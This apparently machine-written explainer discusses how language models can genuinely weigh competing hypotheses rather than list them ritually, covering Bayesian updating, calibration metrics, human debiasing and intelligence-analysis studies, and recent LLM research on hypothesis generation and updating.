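# Training language models to weigh competing hypotheses, and telling real evaluation from ritual listing

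## What it means to weigh rival hypotheses

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to explain things, from medical symptoms to broken software, and in hard cases a model will often name several possible explanations before settling on one. Sometimes it compares them against the evidence, but sometimes it only lists them and gives the answer it already had. Researchers try to tell these two behaviours apart and to find out whether instructions or training can make models compare explanations more often. Much of their vocabulary comes from probability theory and older experiments on human judgement.

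Suppose an engineer asks a model why a web server failed. The model lists three possible causes: faulty new code deployed that evening, an overloaded database and a network fault. It then concludes that the deployment was to blame. The model may have weighed all three causes, or it may have settled on the deployment at once and added the other two because the engineer wanted a list. It could have written exactly the same words either way, so we need other evidence to tell whether it gave the database and the network any weight.

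Each candidate cause is a hypothesis. The deployment is the leading hypothesis, the one the model currently favours, and the other two are its rivals. If listing the hypotheses affects neither the model's conclusion nor its confidence in it, the listing is ritual enumeration.

### The server case in numbers

Bayes' rule, an elementary theorem of probability, gives a standard for what weighing should do. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

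P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose the engineer uses past failures to set priors of 0.6 for a bad deployment, 0.3 for database overload and 0.1 for a network fault. The engineer then finds that the server answers simple network checks immediately, but its pages return errors. This would be likely with a bad deployment or database overload (likelihood 0.8 for each) and unlikely with a network fault (0.1). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.48, 0.24 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.73, gives the posteriors in the fourth column below.

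| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of first clue | Posterior after first clue | Likelihood of second clue | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad deployment | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Database overload | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Network fault | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

After the clue, the deployment is still twice as probable as the overload. A second clue is that the errors rise and fall with the number of visitors. Faulty code would rarely cause that pattern (0.1), an overloaded database often would (0.7), and a congested network might (0.5). The overload is now the most probable cause, at 0.76.

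Evidence is diagnostic when it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how diagnostic it is. The first clue is slightly more probable under the database hypothesis than the second is (0.8 against 0.7), but it doesn't separate that hypothesis from the deployment because it is equally probable under both. The second clue is seven times as probable under an overload as under a bad deployment, so it changes the odds from two to one for the deployment to seven to two against it. The first clue is still strong evidence against the network fault, because diagnosticity depends on which hypotheses we compare.

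A model that writes "the page errors are consistent with a bad deployment" has made a true statement that doesn't help decide between the two main explanations.

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent of each other given the cause, and that exactly one of the three causes is correct. An unlisted fourth cause in effect has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability.

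### When a rival has counted

Few people expect a model to write out this arithmetic, and nobody can read its priors from what it writes. But the example suggests that a model has weighed a rival hypothesis if different evidence about that rival would have changed the model's answer or its confidence.

Suppose the second clue were reversed, so that the errors arrived at a steady rate regardless of traffic. Each likelihood becomes one minus its old value, giving 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, and the posterior becomes 0.85 for the deployment, 0.14 for the database and 0.01 for the network. A model that weighs the database hypothesis should name the database as the cause in the first version of the case and the deployment in the second. A model that names the deployment in both, with equal confidence, has not weighed the database hypothesis, even if it wrote about it at length.

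The criterion concerns what would have happened, so a model can weigh a rival fairly and still reject it. If the second clue had likelihoods of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the probability of the deployment hypothesis would fall from 0.66 to 0.53, but it would still lead. Even unchanged confidence proves little on its own, since a clue that fits two hypotheses equally well should leave their ratio unchanged. Because first ideas are often right, a model that ends with the idea it started with hasn't necessarily listed the alternatives as a ritual.

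The change in the model's answer also has to come from the evidence and go in the direction the evidence supports. If the answer flips when someone reorders the list of hypotheses, the model is responding to their order rather than weighing them.

A model can weigh hypotheses without writing the comparison down. It computes each word through a long series of numerical operations on all the preceding text, and it can compare causes within those operations. A model that replies only "database overload", but would have replied "bad deployment" if the clue had been reversed, still counts as weighing the two causes. A model can also write out a comparison that doesn't determine its answer, as when it settles on the answer well before its written reasoning ends. Researchers therefore use causal tests, in which they change the evidence or the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes.

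### How models produce answers and how developers train them

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. In sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a model answered the server question a hundred times after the first clue, and 66 answers named the deployment as the cause, 33 the database and one the network, the spread would match the Bayesian posterior even if no single answer mentioned a rival. Self-consistency is a method that uses this spread. It samples several separate answers, takes the most common one, and uses that answer's share as a measure of confidence.

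A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought. Since every new token depends on the text so far, a rival hypothesis named in the chain of thought can influence the answer, but it may not.

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. After that, two further methods shape how it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. The quantity to minimise is

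loss = −Σ log p(token | question and all earlier tokens)

with the sum running over the tokens of the example. When another model wrote the examples, or the same model wrote them under a special prompt, the procedure is called distillation. Fine-tuning of this kind rewards resemblance. From a thousand incident reports that each discuss three causes, a model will certainly learn to discuss three causes. Whether it learns to compare them depends on whether comparing helps it to predict the rest of the report, and in a report where the first cause always wins, it doesn't.

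In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, to maximise the expected reward over the responses the model would sample. The model has no example to copy, so what it learns depends on what the scorer measures. A scorer that checks only the final answer does not directly reward or penalise the list of rival hypotheses, while rewarding the number of rivals trains the model to list more of them.

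### Measuring confidence

Half of the criterion concerns confidence, which needs to be measured. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers a model gives with confidence 0.7 should be right. Three measures recur in the research.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. One sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, say 0.6 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8 and so on, and computes

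ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and the other two terms are the share correct and the average confidence in that bin. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A version for several hypotheses sums the squared differences over all of them. If the database was overloaded, the posterior of 0.22, 0.76 and 0.02 scores about 0.11, while the priors would score 0.86.

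AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones:

AUROC = P(confidence in a random correct answer > confidence in a random wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect sorting. The absolute level of confidence makes no difference to it.

These measures can disagree widely. For example, two models might each get seven questions out of ten right. The first reports 0.7 every time, so its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.21. The second reports 0.95 on its correct answers and 0.85 on its wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 and its ECE is a poor 0.29, but its Brier score, 0.22, is almost the same as the first model's. Good calibration is therefore not a reliable sign of careful thought. The first model is perfectly calibrated even though its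 confidence does not respond to any evidence.

### What happened when people tried it

Psychologists have tested the advice to consider alternatives on people for decades. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, started from Francis Bacon's remark that people fail to consider possibilities at odds with what they believe. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

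The content of the instruction may explain why. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, people had to imagine how they would have responded if a given piece of evidence had pointed the other way. This is nearly the working criterion, stated as a procedure people can follow, whereas "be fair" gives them no such procedure.

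*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews several explanations of such effects. In one, people who meet an opposing possibility simply split the difference, so their judgement becomes more moderate, and therefore less biased, without any fresh look at the evidence. The review also describes experiments on whether a taste for risk predicts success as a firefighter. People who explained a second possible relationship as well as the first judged the data more accurately, but a follow-up found no benefit when the alternative was not believable.

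Listing more alternatives can also do harm. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome was likely all along. In the second of two experiments, 79 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and some had to list two or ten ways the other side could have won. Those who knew the result then estimated how probable it would have seemed beforehand, and those who did not know it estimated the probability of a given side's victory. The average estimate was 0.48 among students who did not know the result and 0.58 among those who knew it and listed nothing. It was 0.54 among those asked for two alternatives, not significantly different from either of those figures, and 0.68 among those asked for ten.

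The proposed explanation is that ten alternatives are hard to find (the students averaged just under nine), and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the outcome was almost inevitable. Students who found the task harder did give higher probabilities. It is unclear whether language models have anything like felt difficulty, so the backfire may not occur in them. The experiment still shows that an effect of listing on confidence is not proof of weighing, because listing alternatives pushed the students further towards the result they already knew.

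Intelligence agencies went further and turned the advice into a procedure. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, the analyst draws a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, removes the items that do not discriminate, and picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method does not use priors. In the server case it gives the right answer, since each clue counts against one of the other causes and neither counts against the database. But suppose 95% of past failures came from deployments and only 4% from the database. Given the same two clues, the deployment is then the most likely cause, with a probability of about 0.77, but an analyst using the matrix would still pick the database.

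Dhami and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, half of whom were randomly chosen to receive half a day of ACH training first. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve items of evidence with their probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%. In the trained group 36% picked that tribe, compared with 33% of the untrained group. The training did change how people worked, since 20 of the 25 trained analysts took some account of how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with 8 in the untrained group. It may also have distracted them from the priors, which 12% of the trained group used, compared with 52% of the untrained group. Nine of the 25 trained analysts filled in a matrix of hypotheses and evidence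 but reached a conclusion that did not match it, which is very close to ritual listing.

With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A benefit was also harder to show because the untrained analysts had been told to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and to explain why they rejected the less likely ones. The trial was therefore comparing the matrix with a plain request to weigh alternatives, and it found no advantage for the matrix. Larger studies have not found one either. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 people evidence in different layouts and found that the ACH-style matrix did not reduce reliance on supporting evidence alone, though a matrix with hypotheses in the rows did. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing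 hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, had 159 people with training in credibility assessment play expert witnesses in a child abuse case. ACH made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they relied on. Here too, the control group was already considering alternatives, as German courts require.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models to propose hypotheses for unresolved cases, such as server failures, with and without a library of twelve analytic techniques that included Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. The best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. The ratings came from a judge model that compared the hypotheses on qualities such as breadth and grounding in the facts. The judge did not check whether any rival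 hypothesis would have changed a conclusion.

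## How models generate rival hypotheses

A model can only weigh the hypotheses it has. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether language models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. In one task, 20 Questions, the model has to identify an animal. Nobody can assign a probability to every conceivable animal, so the model starts by naming up to 50 candidates. Strict Bayesian updating cannot add an animal missing from that list, so the experiment departs from it by allowing newly generated candidates to be added during the game.

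### Lists, samples and parallel paths

The simplest way to get rival hypotheses is to ask a model for several in one response. The model writes them in order, so each hypothesis depends on all the earlier ones. This discourages repetition, because a model that has just written "bad deployment" is unlikely to write it again. But the first item can also steer the rest. A list that opens with a bad deployment may continue with a wrong setting and an outdated library, which are also software faults, and never mention a network fault. A model asked for five causes will also usually supply five, even if it assigns the last one a low probability.

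A second way is to ask the same question many times and collect the answers. No response contains anything of the others, so nothing stops them from repeating each other, and they repeat in proportion to the model's own probabilities. If a hypothesis has probability p of appearing in one sample, then

P(it appears at least once in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the server case, the network fault had a probability of about 0.01 after the first clue. Ten samples would include it only about 10% of the time, and a hundred samples about 63% of the time. The first list of three causes might well include it.

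Experimenters can get more varied hypotheses by raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more even. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses 1.3. In the server example, if a single token decided the answer, a temperature of 1.3 would raise the probability of the model answering "network fault" from 1% to about 2.4%.

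A correct answer somewhere in a large set of samples may owe little to reasoning. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, rises with the number of samples. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) conjectured that part of this rise comes from benchmarks whose answers cluster on a few common values, and tested this with a baseline that only enumerates answers. If a hundred blind guesses would also have included the right answer, finding it among a hundred samples is little evidence of the model's reasoning. Self-consistency chooses among the samples by vote, so it can't choose an answer that none of them contains.

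The third way is to branch within a single response. The model interrupts its chain of thought, writes two or more reasoning paths, and merges them in a summary before it continues. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. In "Seen" mode, a later path can draw on the earlier ones, much like a later item in a list. In "Unseen" mode, the software stops each path from drawing on the others, which makes the paths more like separate samples, but they still share everything the model wrote before the split, including any mistakes. Unlike separate samples, they all feed into one summary, where the model can compare them.

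### Why parallel paths become paraphrases

Branching is only useful if the branches differ. Qian and colleagues reproduced Parallel-R1, an earlier system that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason in parallel, and took 1,156 parallel blocks, each with two paths, from its answers to mathematics problems. GPT-5-mini compared the paths on their approach, structure, technique, style of expression and overall strategy, and gave 61.81% of the pairs a similarity score of 0.9 or more. In one example, both paths use the same observation about how a figure's vertices line up, reach the same probability of 1/8, and differ only in wording. The percentage depends on one model's judgment, although the researchers checked its explanations by hand.

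Their explanation starts from the quantity that training maximises:

J = E[ r( ŷ(τ₁, …, τ_K), y* ) ]

Here τ₁ to τ_K are the paths, ŷ is the final answer the model draws from them, and y* is the correct answer. The reward r is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The paths affect the reward only through the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the paths use two methods or repeat one. Suppose one method solves a type of problem 80% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. Training makes the first method more probable because it leads to correct answers more often, and since the same model writes every path, the method becomes more probable in all of them.

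The argument shows that this reward does nothing to protect variety, but not that the reward must destroy it. Two methods that each solve 60% of problems, and fail independently, would together solve 84%. If the summary always picked out the correct result, keeping both methods would earn more reward than keeping one. Collapse is more likely when the summary can't distinguish right paths from wrong ones, because the second method then adds little benefit. Qian and colleagues say their analysis does not establish that collapse is inevitable.

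Their remedy, Diverse Parallel Thinking, adds a penalty on redundancy, in the form of a reward for difference:

R = r_correct + 0.2 × r_format + 0.1 × r_diversity

The format term rewards a correctly laid-out parallel block. The diversity term is the share of path pairs that begin differently, and the main setting compares only the first token. The full formula applies in only two of every ten training steps, so that the model doesn't learn to vary its paths at the expense of correct answers. The first token is easy to check and influences everything after it, but it is a crude measure of diversity, since "First, factor the equation" and "Start by factoring the equation" would earn the full diversity reward. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that paths with different openings can still use the same strategy.

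They trained Qwen-3-4B-Base, a small model, and averaged seven accuracy scores from four mathematics benchmarks. The diversity reward raised the average from 49.3% to 51.3% with hidden paths, and from 48.5% to 49.3% when later paths could draw on earlier ones. The paths' wording changed far more than accuracy. Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two texts use the same words and 1 when they share none, rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93. GPT-5-mini also rated the new paths as more varied in approach and technique.

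The paper's worked example is less convincing. The problem asks how many complex numbers z satisfy z⁵ = z̄, the conjugate of z. Both of the newly trained model's paths solve r⁵ = r, where r is the size of z, and find that r is 0 or 1. One factors the equation, and the other adds a remark about the unit circle. The step that produces the correct total of seven solutions comes only after the paths merge. The Parallel-R1 model makes an algebra mistake before it branches, and both of its paths repeat the mistake and arrive at eight solutions. A path that checked the earlier algebra would have been a real rival, but neither did.

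### Rules that models overlook

Even without this kind of training, a model may favor some explanations so strongly that it rarely generates others. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found such a preference with the blicket test, a task from developmental psychology. The player has to work out which objects, called blickets, make a machine light up. Under the disjunctive ("OR") rule, any one blicket turns on the light, while the conjunctive ("AND") rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together.

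Suppose there are three objects. The player puts object 0 on the machine and the light stays off, then adds object 1 and the light comes on. Object 1 may be enough by itself, or the machine may need both objects. Both explanations fit the observations equally well. Taking object 0 off would show which is right, since the light would stay on if object 1 is enough and go out if the machine needs both.

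GX-Chen and colleagues turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and allowed up to 32 moves. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 and QwQ. Across prompting methods, the models identified the blickets less reliably under the AND rule than under the OR rule, and did worst with eight objects under the AND rule. A simple program that always chose the most informative move solved every game, taking a similar number of moves under both rules, so the AND rule is not inherently harder to discover.

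Poor experiments explain part of the failure. When the researchers gave the models a record of that program's moves, which left only one possible answer, all the models they tested improved under the AND rule. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, though, and GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR. For GPT-4o at least, the preference for OR affects how the model interprets evidence as well as how it collects it.

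Adults have a similar preference. In another version of the test, players first saw evidence pointing to one of the rules, then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds applied the AND rule to the new objects when the first evidence supported it. Adults leaned towards OR anyway, as did most of the models. GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models learned this bias from text that adults wrote, but they did not trace it to any training data.

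Models and people also favour different hypotheses. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers from a hidden set and judges which other numbers belong to it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compares models and people with a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include mathematical rules, such as "even numbers", and intervals, such as "20 to 30". Models relied more on mathematical rules, while people also grouped numbers by similarity. A model that relies mainly on rules may overlook the hypothesis that the numbers are just close together.

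The Bayesian learner also prefers narrower sets, other things being equal. If the examples are 2 and 8, both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, but only seven powers of two, counting 1. If the examples came at random from the hidden set, the pair would be (50/7)², or about 51, times as probable under "powers of two". *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) examines whether language models share this preference. The models it tested did not show the preference strongly when given only the examples, but it began to appear when a chain of thought or the prompt included the possible hypotheses. So a model can miss a difference between two hypotheses that it would respond to if both were stated.

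### Sampling hypotheses and eliminating them

GX-Chen and colleagues treat the blicket bias as a skewed prior, and their remedy flattens it without retraining the model:

1. The model proposes possible rules as short Python functions. One function might return true if object 1 or object 2 is on the machine, and another only if objects 0 and 7 both are.
2. The software rejects duplicates, and the prompt tells the model not to repeat earlier proposals. This continues until the pool has a set number of different functions.
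3. Every function in the pool gets equal weight, however often the model would have proposed it.
4. The model chooses a move that should eliminate as many of the functions as possible.
5. The software runs each function on the objects now on the machine and drops those that predict the wrong state of the light. The model then chooses another move.

In the three-object example, suppose a model's first 20 proposals contain "object 1" 14 times, "object 1 or object 2" five times and "objects 0 and 1 together" once. The last of these, the AND rule, has a probability of 5% if each rule is weighted by how often the model proposed it. Its probability rises to one third after the software removes the duplicates, so a move that tests it becomes much more worthwhile.

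The researchers tried pools of 16, 32, 64 and 96 functions in the eight-object game. Larger pools led to better experiments and better answers, and with enough functions the models did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule. An ordinary program removes a function from the pool only when an observation contradicts it, so the model can't list an AND rule and then ignore it.

The remedy still depends on which hypotheses the model generates. With eight objects and two rules, GX-Chen and colleagues count 512 hypotheses, so even a pool of 96 leaves most of them out. If the true hypothesis isn't in the pool, elimination can't recover it. Weighting the hypotheses equally also discards whatever the model knew about which rules are common. This does little harm in the blicket game, where a player can keep experimenting until one hypothesis remains. It would do more harm where no further tests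 are possible, just as the ACH matrix can mislead an analyst when one cause is much more common than the others.

### Programs as hypotheses

Other researchers have used the same division of labour outside the blicket game. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), which models how people learn new categories, a language model revises a small pool of hypotheses and a separate calculation scores them. Each hypothesis has an English description and a Python version. Short descriptions get a higher prior, and the likelihood depends on whether the program's output matches the evidence.

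*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) applies the idea to programming by example. A user might want to reformat a column of names but not know how to write the program, and so give a few examples of the result instead. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so the system has to find out which one the user means. The language model reads the examples and writes a batch of candidate programs. Software then runs each one on a fixed set of inputs and groups those that give identical outputs. Two differently worded versions of the same program therefore count as one hypothesis, which comparing first tokens cannot ensure.

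Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the usable samples. Chan and Cotterell therefore keep the model's prior, unlike GX-Chen and colleagues. The system picks the input whose correct output should reduce the uncertainty most, and asks for that output. Any program that gives a different output gets zero weight. If the remaining weight rests on too few programs, the model writes a new batch with the latest answers in its prompt. The process ends when one group holds more than half of the weight.

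Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on how many questions an exact version of this procedure needs. If the right group starts with a probability p of at most one half, and every answer carries at least γ bits of information, the number of questions T satisfies

T ≤ ⌊ (1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p)) ⌋ + 1

If each answer gives one bit, a group with a prior of 1/64 needs at most six questions, and one with a prior of 1/1,024 needs at most ten. Even an improbable rival therefore needs few questions, as long as it is in the pool. But the limit only concerns when the procedure stops, and it can stop at the wrong group when that group starts with more weight than the right one and fits every answer the system has asked for.

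The experiments tested six models, with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters, on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions. The baseline was an agent in which the language model chose the questions, wrote the program and decided when to stop. Accuracy rose most for Olmo3-7B with ten starting examples, from 11.3% to 33.2%. Ministral-8B did worse with the new method, falling from 23.9% to 17.0% with one starting example and from 26.4% to 22.6% with ten. The best result for any model was 41.5%.

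The models' overconfident priors were a large part of the problem. In all six models, the group with the most initial weight was correct far less often than its weight implied. Running the code reliably removes programs that the evidence contradicts, but it cannot add a missing program, and an overconfident prior can end the search before the right one is properly tested.

### Measuring generation and selection

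A model may be good at choosing between explanations but poor at thinking of them, and benchmarks have begun to measure the two abilities separately. In *Counter-Hypothesis Generation*, Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues (2026) test whether models can produce alternatives to a hypothesis. Their test set includes a human expert's annotations and counter-hypotheses from OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-r1. They report that even these reasoning models had notable limitations at the task.

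*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tests eight language models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families on abduction, which is reasoning from observations to a plausible explanation. It combines 27 existing datasets from ten domains, including medicine, cybersecurity and detective stories. In some tasks the model writes its own explanation, and in others it chooses from a list.

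ART, a dataset about everyday events, allows a direct comparison because it tests both choosing and writing explanations. With a written chain of thought, Qwen-3.5-27B chose the correct explanation 92.0% of the time, but a judge model accepted only 52.7% of the explanations it wrote. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability. A model can sometimes choose correctly by guessing, and the judge compared each written explanation with a reference answer, so it may have rejected good explanations that differed from the reference.

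Salimi and colleagues also varied whether a model had to choose one option or could choose several. When models could choose several, the average score fell from 40.6% to 36.6% on True Detective, a set of mystery stories, and from 54.1% to 27.0% on the medical dataset DiagnosisArena. The lower scores count only exact matches, in which the model selects every correct option and no wrong ones.

On DiagnosisArena, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 51.9%, close to the single-choice result. F1 combines the share of chosen options that are correct with the share of correct options that the model chose. If one diagnosis is correct and a model selects it together with one wrong diagnosis, the exact-match score is 0 and the F1 score is 0.67. Much of the 27-point loss could therefore come from models that found the right diagnosis but failed to rule out a rival. Some of those rivals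 may have been reasonable to keep, but exact-match scoring treats them the same as careless choices.

Asking for a chain of thought helped when the model had to link several pieces of evidence, but often hurt when it had to come up with its own explanation. Within datasets, longer chains of thought went with lower accuracy, possibly only because models write more about harder cases.

One task in the benchmark tests whether models change their hypothesis as evidence arrives. Salimi and colleagues took cases from AthenaBench, in which the model has to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks, and revealed 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns. The model could see all the earlier evidence and had to name one group after each turn. Models rarely moved away from their first answer. The researchers had turned the models' built-in reasoning off or to its minimum setting for this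 task, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length between turns. The models also had no place to record a second suspect.

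## What happens when a prompt asks for several hypotheses

In the cyberattack task, the models had nowhere to write down a second suspect. An obvious remedy is a prompt that makes them name one. Researchers have tried many wordings, which differ mainly in how much work the model has to do after it has named its hypotheses. For the failed web server, five common instructions compare like this:

| Instruction | Work required after naming the causes | What the model can still skip |
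|---|---|---|
| List three causes | None, beyond giving an answer | Any comparison |
| Consider alternatives before answering | Think again about the first answer | Saying which clue decides the matter |
| Give reasons for and against each cause | Match some evidence to each cause | Checking the same clue against the other causes |
| Fill in an evidence matrix | Judge every clue against every cause | Basing the answer on the matrix |
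| Keep a record and update it | Revise the entries as clues arrive | Making changes of the right size |

A model that gives reasons for each cause separately can cite the page errors as evidence for both a bad deployment and an overloaded database. A matrix puts the errors in a single row, which shows that they fit both causes. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool of this kind for human analysts. A language model marks each item as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim, and the software lists first the items that best distinguish between the claims. One example compares building protected lanes across a whole city with building them only on busy roads. A fall in injuries supports both plans, while an objection about access for emergency vehicles distinguishes between them. The analyst can overrule the model's marks.

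*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults by questioning the user. The system can change the weights on its hypotheses only when an answer brings new, informative evidence.

### Corrections that arrive late

Some of the clearest evidence that a list can do harm comes from conversations where a user clarifies an ambiguous request. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues at Meta (2026) give the example of a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and writes polished, strategic prose. The user then explains that the review is an engineering post-mortem on a failed launch. The assistant adds root causes, but the memo still reads like a board paper. The researchers call this old-hypothesis contamination, which means that traces of an interpretation the user has ruled out remain in the answer's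 wording, meaning or structure.

The hypotheses here concern what the user wants, but Bayes' rule applies as before. Let z⁻ be the old interpretation, z⁺ the correct one and c the clarification. Someone who meant a board meeting would hardly say it was a post-mortem, so P(c | z⁻) is close to zero, and the posterior of z⁻ should be close to zero too. Few clues are as diagnostic as this. Lin and colleagues express contamination as

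C(y; z⁻, z⁺) = max(0, φ(y, z⁻) − φ(y, z⁺))

where φ(y, z) is the support that the output y gives to the interpretation z. In the experiments, a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the contamination.

The main tests used 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistants. Given the same information in different orders, Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks and Flash on 55.4% when the clarification came before the ambiguous request, compared with 42.8% and 45.7% when it came after. Lin and colleagues accept that other kinds of sensitivity to order may contribute. But a simple preference for the latest message would have produced the opposite result, with higher success when the clarification came last.

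Performance suffered most on coding tasks. In ambiguous-first conversations, the models succeeded on 24.4% of coding tasks and 69.3% of writing tasks, and average contamination was 0.256 for coding and 0.125 for writing. A wrong guess about the audience affects some sentences, which the model can edit, but a wrong guess about what input a function should accept affects the whole program. The models also acknowledged corrections to code more often (93.5%) than they acted on them (86.4%).

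### Listing interpretations and updating them

Lin and colleagues then compared ways of handling the conversation. Average contamination was 0.177 when the model received only the conversation, 0.182 with a chain of thought, 0.228 with a running summary, and 0.295 with a ledger that held one current interpretation. A prompt to keep several hypotheses raised average contamination to 1.029, almost six times the level for the conversation alone.

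They also varied K, the number of hypotheses the model had to keep. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7% with one hypothesis to 10.7% with three and 19.1% with five. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 22.6% to 5.8% and then 5.0%. Averaged over the two models, success was about 14% with one hypothesis and 12% with five, so the average alone would show almost no effect.

These numbers should be read with care. A ledger with one interpretation, which sounds much like K = 1, gave 44.6% success across the two models. Either the tasks in this comparison were harder, or something in the prompt other than the number of hypotheses lowered the models' success. The contamination score may also be misleading, because if a model prints its list as part of the answer, the text necessarily includes the old interpretation, and the judge may count it. Lin and colleagues treated the multi-hypothesis prompt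 as a supplementary test and left it out of their main comparison.

Their explanation rests on a distinction between listing hypotheses and updating them. To list interpretations, a model only has to write them down. To update them, it has to keep them tentative, track which open details would change the answer, shift its belief as evidence arrives, and remove whatever the evidence contradicts. As a rule for the set of live hypotheses H, the last step is

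H_new = {z in H_old that c does not contradict} ∪ {interpretations that c suggests}

The model should then write a new answer from H_new rather than patch the old one. In the blicket game, an ordinary program removed hypotheses. Here the model has to remove them itself, and a prompt that only asks for K hypotheses doesn't ask it to.

Two small experiments tested this account. In the first, called rollback, the researchers told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. If each condition had 40 conversations, which would fit these percentages, the gain was four extra successes. The second compared four ways of responding to an ambiguous request:

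| Response | Committed to a wrong interpretation | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask the user first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then write from the clarified request | 0% | 0 |

Listing assumptions helped a little. The last method, two-phase answering, removed the problem in this small test, partly by getting the decisive evidence before the model wrote anything. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model weighs interpretations when there is nobody to ask.

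The success rates do measure conclusions, in the sense that they show whether the finished work met the clarified request. But one of the two models tested was also the judge, and both models date from 2025.

Other prompts have also helped some models and hurt others. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), an instruction to reconsider raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a subset of the MATH competition problems by 5.97 percentage points and lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.19. Chan and Cotterell tested their program-guessing system with four prompts that differed in how strongly they asked for programs that would disagree on new inputs. No prompt was best for every model, though with about 100 problems per setting, small differences could be noise.

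### Considering alternatives in chemistry

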